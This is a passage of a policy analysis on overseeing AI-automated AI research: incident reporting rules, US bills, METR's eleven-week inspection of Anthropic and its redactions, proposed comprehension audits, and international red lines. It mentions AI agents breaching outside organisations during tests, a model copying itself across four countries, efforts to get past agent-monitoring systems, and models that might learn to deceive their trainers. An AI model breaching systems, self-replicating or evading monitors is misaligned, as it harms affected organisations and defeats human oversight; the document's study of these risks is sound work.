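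The figure of 84 days also doesn't distinguish slow detection from slow notification. A developer that reports a breach on day 84 meets a 72-hour deadline if it found the breach on day 81, but is 80 days late if it found it on day 1. A useful report would therefore give the date of discovery as well as the date of the event. California's form does not require the date of discovery. The statute, in Counsel Stack's copy, lists the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use. An official couldn't tell from these whether the company had met the 15-day deadline.

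On 9 September OpenAI proposed a rule that would have covered both cases. Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that a developer should give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security its models bypass without permission during development or testing. The duty would apply if the models materially access, alter or destroy protected systems or confidential information. The notice would go to the victim, and it would be required even if nobody had been injured. The rule still needs a specific deadline in place of "prompt", and "materially" leaves the developer room to decide that a few opened files don't count.

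Voluntary disclosure improved after July. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April, and the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident of its own in August. Both deserve credit, but their disclosures also show that such breaches could stay out of public view for months until another company's case became news.

### What researchers and companies propose

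Incident reports cover things that have gone wrong, so they would not reveal that a company's research had sped up threefold without a mishap. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published in September 2026 by the research group GovAI, proposes compulsory, regular reports on research automation to fill that gap. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field. They also include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies would have to write the reports.

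They find that existing laws either do not adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or do not specify what companies should measure. They suggest that governments consider requiring four indicators in particular:

- how much of the research AI does, for instance the fraction of research contributions that come from AI systems;
- how fast AI is progressing, for instance in algorithmic efficiency;
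- how the company divides research spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers;
- whether and how AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions.

The division of spending is the least obvious of these disclosures but may be the most useful for forecasting. Suppose a company's software improves twice as fast as last year. If the company doubled its spending on experiments, the cause may be extra chips, and progress could slow when chips run short. If spending on experiments stayed the same and the company ran ten times as many automated researchers, the feedback loop is a better explanation. Outsiders who saw only the faster progress could not tell these cases apart. Spending figures would also help estimate the returns parameter r, which existing studies derive from rough substitutes such as the number of people publishing papers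 in a field.

The GovAI paper proposes that these reports go to governments and outside auditors. It also proposes that companies disclose how they decide to widen internal access to a model, how staff supervise the model and what incidents it has caused. Beyond reporting, the paper suggests that governments consider independent tests before internal deployment, assessors based inside the companies, limits on how quickly capabilities may increase, and ways to pause particular research jobs in a data centre.

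The strictest reporting would apply to companies at the frontier of AI research ability, or to those whose systems pass a set level of that ability. A frontier test would stop covering a company that fell behind, even if its systems were as capable as those that caused concern a year earlier. A fixed level would keep that company covered, but as the technology spread, the rule could eventually cover dozens of firms with little to report.

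The Institute for Progress also wants companies to publish data on general AI progress, their models' research abilities and their own use of AI in research, including how far internal models are ahead of public ones. However, it recommends against legally requiring any of this. It thinks Congress should mandate disclosure only for risk management, incidents and model behaviour specifications, the documents that describe the values and rules a company trains its models to follow.

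A voluntary system would keep the law small, and the institute can point out that AI companies used to publish such data freely. OpenAI, for example, described GPT-3's architecture and training in detail in 2020. Companies stopped because secrecy became valuable, and it is more valuable now. A company could also publish a figure while it looks good and drop it afterwards, so outsiders would lose the data just when it became interesting.

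OpenAI proposed a federal law in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) goes through the proposal provision by provision. The proposal would have companies explain publicly how they track progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI) and share measurements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small US government body that tests AI models. CAISI would develop the measures with the companies and other experts.

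Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, objects that a duty to monitor something cannot bind anyone until there is an agreed way to measure it. She also warns that "whoever defines the RSI benchmark defines what counts as dangerous", so an official measure built on industry's data and advice could become an industry standard with a government label. She wants CAISI to consult the companies openly, publish its methods, have others validate them and keep the final say. The blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks, and she worries that if Congress did this before CAISI had working measures, SB 53 would be gone with nothing yet in its place.

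OpenAI's June blueprint asked for reports of incidents "involving deployed models", which would have left out the agents that attacked Hugging Face a month later. By September OpenAI was calling for notice of breaches during development and testing, and said it was designing its own reporting system to cover internal use. Lehane still supports common measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement, and adds that governments should agree on when development should slow or stop.

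### Bills in Congress

Several federal bills would cover internal use more extensively than the state laws do. The Institute for Progress describes three, including the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026. The Act would require developers to report incidents within 72 hours and state whether internal use was involved. Developers would also have to send the Department of Commerce periodic, confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, much like those California requires.

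The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from June 2026, comes closest to making recursive improvement a trigger for reporting. It would require a report when an internal model has shown, "when unprompted", that it can materially accelerate or automate AI development. Companies would therefore have to report the ability before it causes any harm. But a model that does research for a company nearly always acts on instructions, so the company could argue that the model had never shown the ability unprompted. Removing "when unprompted" would make the bill much stronger but also much broader, since nearly every coding agent speeds up AI development to some extent.

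The third bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act of May 2025, would protect staff who report dangers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 would let officials demand code, data and weights, but Kwon and Casper find that it would be enforceable only after a company released a model externally.

Another bipartisan bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, concerns how companies train and test their largest models and would leave the details to the Federal Trade Commission. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) quotes Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, who thinks the bill is more about creating new ways to sue AI companies than about transparency. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the commission, expects companies to worry about leaving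 the rules to an agency that critics call politicised.

### How much progress fits into a quarter

The faster AI improves, the more progress each quarterly report covers. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic is 1.9 times as fast as it used to be. At that pace, a quarterly report would cover what used to be 5.7 months of progress, with a range of 4.5 to 8.4 months given the estimate's margin of error.

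The delay before the regulator receives the report makes this worse. If the report is due a month after the quarter ends, a change made on the first day of the quarter is four months old when the regulator hears of it. At twice the old pace, the company has by then made what used to be eight months of progress. For each report to cover what used to be three months of progress, the company would have to report about every six and a half weeks. At five times the old pace, it would have to report every 18 days.

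The GovAI paper calculates how quickly a fixed schedule could fall behind. It uses average estimates from three areas of AI research and assumes that AI does all the work, with no shortage of chips or data. Software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as it was at the start. By then a regulator would have received five quarterly reports, and the sixth would cover as much progress as two and a half years at the original pace. These assumptions favor rapid acceleration, but if they are even roughly right, a yearly review of a safety framework would be nearly useless.

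The alternative is to require a report whenever a measurement changes by a set amount, such as each time the share of a company's research led by AI rises by ten percentage points. Anthropic's share rose from about 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, which would have triggered reports at about 11% and 21%. Quarterly reporting would also have produced two reports in that period, but the triggered reports would have come sooner if most of the rise had happened within a few weeks.

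Percentage points are a poor trigger for reports when most of the work is already automated, because a rise from 90% to 99% could mean a tenfold increase in speed. At that stage, it would be better to require a report each time the human share of the work halves, from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%. A rule could include both triggers and require a report at whichever comes first.

If a company has to report only when a measurement crosses a limit, a regulator who receives no report can't tell whether nothing has changed or the company has stopped measuring. Staff might also adjust the measurement to stay just under the limit. Fixed reporting dates make a missing report obvious, and they make companies easier to compare because everyone reports on the same period. Triggered reports aren't necessarily faster, either. If a company calculates the figure only once a quarter, a triggered report will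 arrive no sooner than a quarterly one would.

The two methods therefore work best together. A company could take the measurement every two weeks, file a short report each quarter whatever the result, and file an extra one within days if the figure crosses a trigger. The trigger could be quite sensitive, because a false alarm would lead to little more than an unnecessary report. The law should also set the measurement schedule, because otherwise a company could delay a report by delaying the measurement.

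### Cost, secrets and paperwork

Reporting takes staff away from other work, and Khan warns that audits and evaluations could act as a tollbooth for a start-up trying to reach the frontier. The cost of reports alone should be modest. If ten people spend two weeks on each quarterly report, the total is 80 weeks of work a year, less than two full-time employees would do. A company with $500 million in revenue can easily afford that. The burden would be heavier during rapid progress, when triggered reports came often and the same experts were busy with the models, but the information would also be most useful then.

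**Trade secrets.** Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the transparency bill, says lawmakers don't want companies to give away their "secret sauce". The Institute for Progress replies that leading companies in the US and China probably already understand most industry-wide technical measures, so publishing them would not change who is ahead. That argument is less convincing for figures about a single company, because a company that learned a rival had moved a third of its chips from one method to another would have a good idea which method was working.

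Sending those figures to the government in confidence solves much of this problem but creates others. The office that holds every leading company's research plans becomes a target for spies. Independent researchers can't check the figures, and officials may miss something that outsiders would have spotted. Companies could reasonably publish how automated their research is and how fast it is progressing, and keep the details of spending and methods confidential.

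The objection that seems hardest to answer is that more data might not settle anything. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that experts disagree about acceleration partly because they make different assumptions about how AI research works. New data on automation may fit several of those assumptions, so it could be difficult to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance. Agreeing on definitions can also take years. Khan notes that in 2022 Congress required companies to report serious cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and four years later officials had still not decided which attacks counted.

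But reports can be useful without settling the theoretical dispute. They could show that one company had automated far more than the others, or that its safety staff were reviewing a shrinking share of the work, and either would give an official good reason to ask questions. CSET itself favours better access to such indicators. A company risks more by misleading a regulator than by writing a flattering blog post, since SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

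A government could also misuse the powers that come with the information. The GovAI paper gives the example of an administration that slows research at every company except one it favours. This is a stronger argument against discretionary powers to halt research than against reporting, but a government could do similar damage by demanding detailed figures from only some companies. A rule that requires every company to report the same information on the same dates makes this harder.

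### Protection for whistleblowers

A regulator usually can't tell what a company's report leaves out. An employee might be able to, but has good reason to keep quiet if the company can fire them for speaking up. Khan considers whistleblower protection one of the easiest parts of a federal law to write, because Congress can copy from existing laws on financial fraud. But she adds that the protection depends on how well the law defines its terms. An employee who reports a "severe risk" has to be able to convince a court that the danger met the law's definition.

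California's SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. But the act protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices that an agent has started a training run nobody approved may not qualify. The state's general whistleblower law would protect an engineer who reported a crime, but starting that run might not be a crime.

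Lawmakers also removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protection shortly before passing the bill, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Contractors often test models or review their output, so they may see problems that permanent staff miss. The EU's whistleblower directive, which applies to breaches of the AI Act, covers contractors and, in some circumstances, protects people who go to the press. The RAISE Act had no whistleblower protection of its own when Kwon and Casper compared the laws, but New York's general labour law protects employees and independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety.

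Fewer people may be able to use these protections as research becomes more automated. If 50 people work on a training method, a regulator has 50 possible sources. If agents do the work and two people approve it, a problem stays hidden if both stay silent, and they may have made the mistake themselves.

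## Independent inspectors inside AI companies

Auditors routinely look for omissions, whereas whistleblowing depends on someone deciding that the risk is worth taking. Dean Ball argued for auditors in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in Hyperdimensional in February 2026. He asked readers to imagine a law that required Walmart to publish its income in a world without auditors. Walmart could comply by publishing a number, but investors would have little more reason to trust the company than before.

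Ball thinks AI companies are close to that position. California and New York make them publish safety policies, but neither state has a way to check whether the companies follow them. Disputes about what a policy requires are therefore argued out online, as happened when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model after California's law took effect. Ball doesn't want officials to write detailed safety standards, because he doubts they could do it well. The companies' own policies are then the only standards, which makes it more important to check that companies follow them. Auditing is also fairly cheap. From a quick analysis by an AI model, he estimates that audit fees average less than 0.1% of a public company's revenue, or under $20 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

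AI auditors would have a harder job than accountants, though. An accountant can compare reported income with invoices and bank statements, under rules that took decades to settle. Nobody has comparable rules for measuring how fast AI research is accelerating, so an inspector has to decide what to measure as well as check the figures. METR had to do both when it went into Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

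### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, a small METR team tried to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. According to METR's summary, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length on his blog thezvi, Anthropic supplied:

- benchmark scores for its internal models, with sample tasks and the amounts its agents had spent on them;
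- past data on how efficiently it trained and ran its models;
- the computing power it used for different kinds of training, and its spending on AI agents over time;
- staff numbers, records of which people had contributed to which advances, and counts of code;
- staff surveys, internal analyses, and documents about research that AI had done on its own.

METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. The two sides agreed in advance on a wide range of questions, but left out particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it relied heavily on scores Anthropic had produced.

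Two Anthropic researchers worked closely with METR's team, collecting data, doing analysis and commenting on METR's work. METR believed that nobody at the company knew more than these two about measuring acceleration. Outsiders could easily have misread the records without such help, but the help also gave employees of the inspected company a lot of influence over how the inspectors understood the records.

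METR's main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, which produced the figure of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying, more plainly, that Anthropic seems to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

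Only Anthropic's staff could use the latest models in the comparison. The Indian Express lists three, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4 and which finished training between July and October. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model because it includes these models. Including them also makes the figure hard to check, because no outsider can test them again. They can change the trend considerably, since the later period is only a year long and they come at the end of it.

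### How firm the estimate is

This confidence interval covers the scatter in the scores, but not the possibility that the index measures progress poorly. METR therefore gave a wider range based on its own judgment, saying it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. At the old pace, the past year's progress would have taken a little under 16 months if the figure is 1.3, and three years if it is 3.

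Lorica reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. All of these estimates are above 1 but some are below 2, so the evidence that Anthropic has sped up is stronger than the evidence that it has doubled its pace.

The 1.4 may reflect slow earlier growth at Anthropic. METR itself lists reasons why the company's growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow. For example, if its models had gained 10 points a year in that period and 19 points a year since, their rate of improvement would have risen by a factor of 1.9. But if a normal rate were 14 points a year, they would now be improving only about 1.4 times as fast as normal.

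METR also admits that the index uses tasks whose answers are easy to verify, so it is open to Naam's objection that benchmarks exaggerate progress on real work. The estimate could also be too low, because some of the growth rates METR saw had recently risen again and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effect.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI would have been about 1.2. AI would then be making Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

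That is far below the twelvefold gain that employees claimed for their own work in informal polls. A few months earlier, with an older model, they had estimated about sixfold. METR's *Featured Research* summarises a separate survey of 349 technical workers, in which the typical respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR saw reasons to doubt even that. Employees also told METR that AI mostly sped up research by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

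METR's finding on bottlenecks may matter most, because it bears on whether the acceleration will continue. The team saw no evidence that a shortage of new algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would seriously limit progress in the next 12 months. But it changed its mind several times as it received more detailed information, and said it was not confident in its current view. Inspectors may fail to find a bottleneck because they haven't received the document that describes it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic removed METR's analysis of the bottlenecks from the public version, so outside experts on chips or data can't point out anything the team missed.

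METR's staff had not expected this result. Most of those who worked on the project came to believe that the pace had roughly doubled, although some disagreement remained. They deserve some extra trust for changing their minds because of evidence, but outsiders cannot examine most of that evidence.

### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before METR published it. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on that material, which they did. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

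Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, who oversees the company's scaling policy, accepted in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he said the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right choice, but said it was still weighing the arguments.

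This is a good reason to keep a training method secret, because a rival could copy it within weeks. It is a weaker reason to hide the size of the acceleration, since a rival who learns that Anthropic's pace has risen 1.9 times rather than 1.6 times learns nothing about how to match it. Yet KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story, reports that the redactions also limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. Anthropic may have had a legitimate worry there too, as a breakdown by type of training would show rivals where the gains were coming from. Commercial secrecy and public safety both favour removing the same passage, so readers can't tell which one led to a particular redaction, and Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public.

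METR wrote that even with the published report, the public would have to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal for questions this important.

The public and private versions of an earlier risk report show what private access can add. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic said in its public report of August 2026 that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

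Nothing in the public sentence was clearly false, but it would have led readers to think that Anthropic was well below a doubling, the level at which its own threshold applies. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". An auditor could not have discovered the understatement from the public version alone.

### Between publication and secrecy

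A company can let a second reviewer check an inspector's work without publishing all of it. The reviewer reads the full report and says publicly whether the conclusions follow from the evidence and whether the redactions are reasonable. METR has done something similar for a report Anthropic wrote in 2025 on the risk that its models would carry out sabotage. METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts, asked for more evidence, and published a review. Another organisation could do the same for METR's 100 pages. The public would still have to trust somebody, but two groups are less likely to both be wrong than one is, provided the second is independent of the first and of the company.

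A government body could also receive the full report. Staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, could compare evidence from different companies, which no company would let a rival do. Mowshowitz prefers a more forceful version and supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would not depend on the company's goodwill. But politicians who obtain a dramatic document may want to quote from it, and companies that expect this will write less down.

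Alternatively, Anthropic could agree to publish the removed passages after a year, when rivals would have discovered many of the methods themselves. Readers would see them too late to influence the decisions METR's report covered, but the inspectors would know that others would eventually check their reasoning. Some secrets would stay valuable for longer, so someone outside the company would have to decide whether to grant extensions.

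METR used another arrangement for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and see the reasoning the models wrote before answering. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR prepared a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could disclose. The companies had no editorial control over METR's conclusions. A joint report can describe a weakness without identifying the company that has it, which makes companies more willing to take part but leaves customers and officials not knowing which company to question.

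Each additional inspector who reads a company's secrets also increases the risk of a leak. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public AI models, and had later systematically probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it may have a much smaller security team than the AI companies whose secrets it holds.

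### Access, pay and the power to stop work

METR's list of publications includes reviews of risk reports, tests of new Anthropic and OpenAI models before their release, and an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities.

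Redactions are less of a problem for tests like these. An inspector who finds a flaw in a monitoring system can demonstrate it to the company, which can fix it even if outsiders never see the details. An estimate of acceleration is useful mainly to outsiders, so it loses much more of its value if it is kept secret.

All of this work was temporary and depended on an invitation. In September 2026, as part of his plan for slowing AI development, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with continuing access to its staff and data. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this. McCandlish said that METR's assessment had begun well before the commitment and was separate from it, though he called it a good illustration of why evaluators help.

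An embedded evaluator could follow a model from the first experiments. METR's team left at the end of October, so it has no special knowledge of a model that finishes training in December. But people who spend a year among a company's researchers may come to share their assumptions, or hesitate to embarrass colleagues they like. Replacing some of the evaluators every few months would reduce that risk, although each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

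Much shallower inspections are also called audits. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares the existing schemes. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but its auditors check only whether a company has management processes for AI. A voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum covers evaluators' independence and their access to AI systems and data, but does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who do the work. A more demanding scheme has four levels of assurance, and from the second level upwards auditors spend months inside the company and interview its staff. METR's visit was similar in length and method, but METR studied the pace of research, whereas that scheme concentrates on governance, security and safety procedures.

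Donations fund METR, which accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it free access to their models. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. A company therefore can't threaten to withhold a fee, but it can stop inviting METR, and an inspector who wants to return has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

Companies pay their own financial auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to overlook problems. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for the energy company Enron than from auditing it, and it approved accounts that hid enormous debts. An AI auditor that also sold security advice to its clients would face the same temptation. Companies could instead pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the inspectors.

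The US administration has so far encouraged AI companies to police themselves. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord promising to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that dismissed its auditor after a critical report would violate the accord without breaking any law.

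State legislators have tried to strengthen outside auditing through SB 315 in Illinois and SB 813 and AB 1405 in California. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection against lawsuits. Hadfield, a proponent of comprehension audits, has similarly argued for private regulators licensed by the government. Such bodies could hire experts faster than a government agency can. But if developers choose who certifies them and gain legal protection from the certificate, they will look for a lenient certifier, so the state has to be willing to withdraw licences.

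AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would give people a way to report an auditor's misconduct. A register would make it easier to find out who had inspected a company and whether anyone had complained about them. The register would not by itself require an AI company to hire a registered auditor.

METR had no power to halt work at Anthropic. It could only publish its findings, and Anthropic could remove parts of them first. Financial auditors can't close a business either, but if they refuse to approve its accounts, lenders and investors become alarmed. AI companies don't yet face a comparable reaction. A stronger inspector might have the right to delay a particular training run for two weeks while the board decides what to do. The time limit would reduce the damage from a false alarm, and the delay would prevent busy managers from ignoring a warning.

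### When nobody understands the work

Inspectors learn a great deal by asking staff how things work, but this helps little if the staff don't know. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more and that colleagues are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models carry out. An Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and they realise they have no idea what they have been doing.

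Earlier research on overseeing AI mostly concerned work too difficult for people to understand. Bodkin and colleagues think reviewers will have too much work to check long before it becomes too difficult. If agents make a hundred changes in a day, a competent engineer could understand any one of them but can't study them all. Existing measures of automation don't capture this problem, because the person who supervises a task that Claude "leads" can approve the result without understanding it.

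In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues therefore proposed comprehension audits, which test people where other audits test documents or software. The procedure has five steps:

1. Independent auditors follow the company's work and choose an important contribution, such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. It may consist of hundreds of changes to the code or hundreds of agent runs, but they count as one contribution if they serve one purpose.
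2. The auditors study the contribution and identify the people who directed the work and accepted the results. Those people are responsible for all of it, however much of it AI did.
3. The auditors question them in a meeting similar to the oral defence of a thesis. They may not use AI to answer. No single person has to know everything, but somebody in the group has to understand each key aspect.
4. The auditors grade the answers. If the grade is too low, the group must stop developing the contribution and hold back any release that depends on it until they have put the problem right. They can appeal.
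5. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything. The company must also withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards until the pattern ends.

Contributors need a thorough understanding of the design, how the code behaves and the process that produced it, and good familiarity with the main findings and analysis. The auditors would not expect them to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the field can reliably do that. This is a fair standard for employees, but it leaves a serious gap, because a team could explain its training method perfectly without knowing that the model had learned to deceive them.

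The paper gives stronger evidence for the problem than for the remedy. Bodkin and colleagues examined leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that the amount of code was rising while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. The rate was far lower still for accounts that run fleets of automated agents. Fewer comments could partly mean cleaner code, and a reviewer can read carefully without commenting, so this is only an indirect sign of declining attention. Bodkin and colleagues also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those who had AI help understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster on average. The effect may be smaller for experts working on a system they already know.

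The evidence that audits would change behaviour is older and comes from outside AI research. In a 1996 experiment, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system's output more and were less inclined to follow it blindly. If AI researchers react the same way, the prospect of an audit could improve their understanding even of work the auditors never select.

Auditing a sample costs less than auditing every contribution and works well for finding widespread failures. If the responsible people don't understand 10% of a company's contributions, auditors who examine 30 chosen at random have a 96% chance of finding at least one failure. At 1%, the chance falls to 26%. A single change that nobody understands could introduce a serious flaw, so companies would still need automated monitoring and ordinary tests.

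The auditors also have to understand the work, and few people outside the leading companies do. They will be tempted to ask an AI model to explain it. If that model is from the same family as the one that did the work, they could accept the same mistaken explanation as the people they are examining. They would do better to prepare with a different company's model, or to ask contributors to predict the result of a small experiment and then run it, since a correct prediction is harder to fake than a fluent explanation.

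Pausing after a failed audit would also set a company back in a close race, so a company is unlikely to adopt a strict version alone. Managers might agree to the audits and then press for a low pass mark. Somebody outside the company would therefore have to see the grades, even if the details of the contribution stayed secret.

These audits would be hardest to pass in a closed loop. Someone would still have decided to let the system run and to use its output, and the proposal would require that person to explain the system's work without AI. If nobody could, the work would have to stop.

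## International bans, pauses and their verification

An audit that halts work at one company does not stop its competitors, some of which are in other countries. Several groups have therefore proposed international rules. All of them worry about AI that improves itself, but their proposals would stop or slow quite different things.

### What each proposal would forbid or slow

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings on the dangers of advanced AI. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed that AI should never "be able to" copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The rule covers new systems of similar or greater ability as well as exact copies, so it would apply to a model that trains its successor from scratch.

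The words "be able to" make this a limit on what a system can do, whether or not it ever does it. By that standard, the Qwen model that copied itself across four countries in Palisade's test has probably crossed the line, since it needed no help after the first instruction. For self-improvement, "approval" is harder to interpret. A manager who accepts a hundred AI-written changes a day without reading them has approved them, but this is hardly what the scientists intended. "Assistance" is a stronger condition, because a system that improves itself without human help would violate it even if somebody had approved the process at the start.

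The Beijing group also wanted governments to register the largest training runs and to let companies sell worldwide only if their home country's rules passed an international audit. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later IDAIS meeting, proposed an international body that could eventually set standards for verification.

In September 2025, more than 300 prominent people, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Their call, published in French as *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, leaves the choice of lines to later talks between scientists and diplomats. The encyclopedia article *Global call for AI red lines* lists autonomous replication among the bans the call suggests. Leaving the lines undecided probably helped attract signatories as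 different as OpenAI's chief scientist and the Chinese AI company Z.ai, who may not agree on where the limits should be.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, have drafted an agreement with actual numbers. They believe that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, an AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, and that building one soon could lead to human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the US and China to lead a coalition that would:

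- prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 operations;
- approve and monitor every run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations;
- prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities;
- prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify.

People could keep using today's models, but some of them took more computing to train than the upper limit would allow. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so its developer could not legally train it again. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computing makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms keep making it possible to train more capable models with the same amount. They expect the halt to last decades if necessary. They concede that it would give up useful technology,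 end the American lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also concede that governments do not yet have the will to agree to it.

In the July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier", computer scientists asked for much less, urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing frontier AI. More than 1,300 of them signed it, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Someone who opposes slowing down today could sign it, since the request is only to make slowing down possible.

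Amodei went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and public institutions could catch up. His plan began with embedded evaluators, followed by coordination within the industry and then between countries. He made clear in the sequel that he did not want a halt.

OpenAI objects to fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, which is much the same as a closed loop. Lehane writes that it is not happening, and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". OpenAI does aim to build automated researchers that work on both capabilities and safety under human supervision. Its position does not specify how much supervision is enough or who decides that full autonomy has become safe.

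Suppose agents at an AI company design a model that will take 10^25 operations to train, and a senior researcher studies and approves the plan. Scher and colleagues would prohibit the run because of its size. The Beijing scientists might allow it if the researcher gave real assistance. OpenAI would probably regard it as supervised research, and Amodei would want the company to wait before using the finished model to build another. The run would look much the same to an outsider if the researcher had approved the plan without reading it, but far fewer of these people would defend it.

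### The case against slowing down

The Trump administration treats AI mainly as a contest with China. Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" the technology, the Associated Press reported. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the US is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That would give both countries a reason to keep developing AI.

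The risk of losing to a rival is a strong argument against slowing down alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries that nobody else joined might last a couple of years before another developer reached the same point. The argument is much weaker against a pause that binds every serious competitor, if each can tell whether the others are complying.

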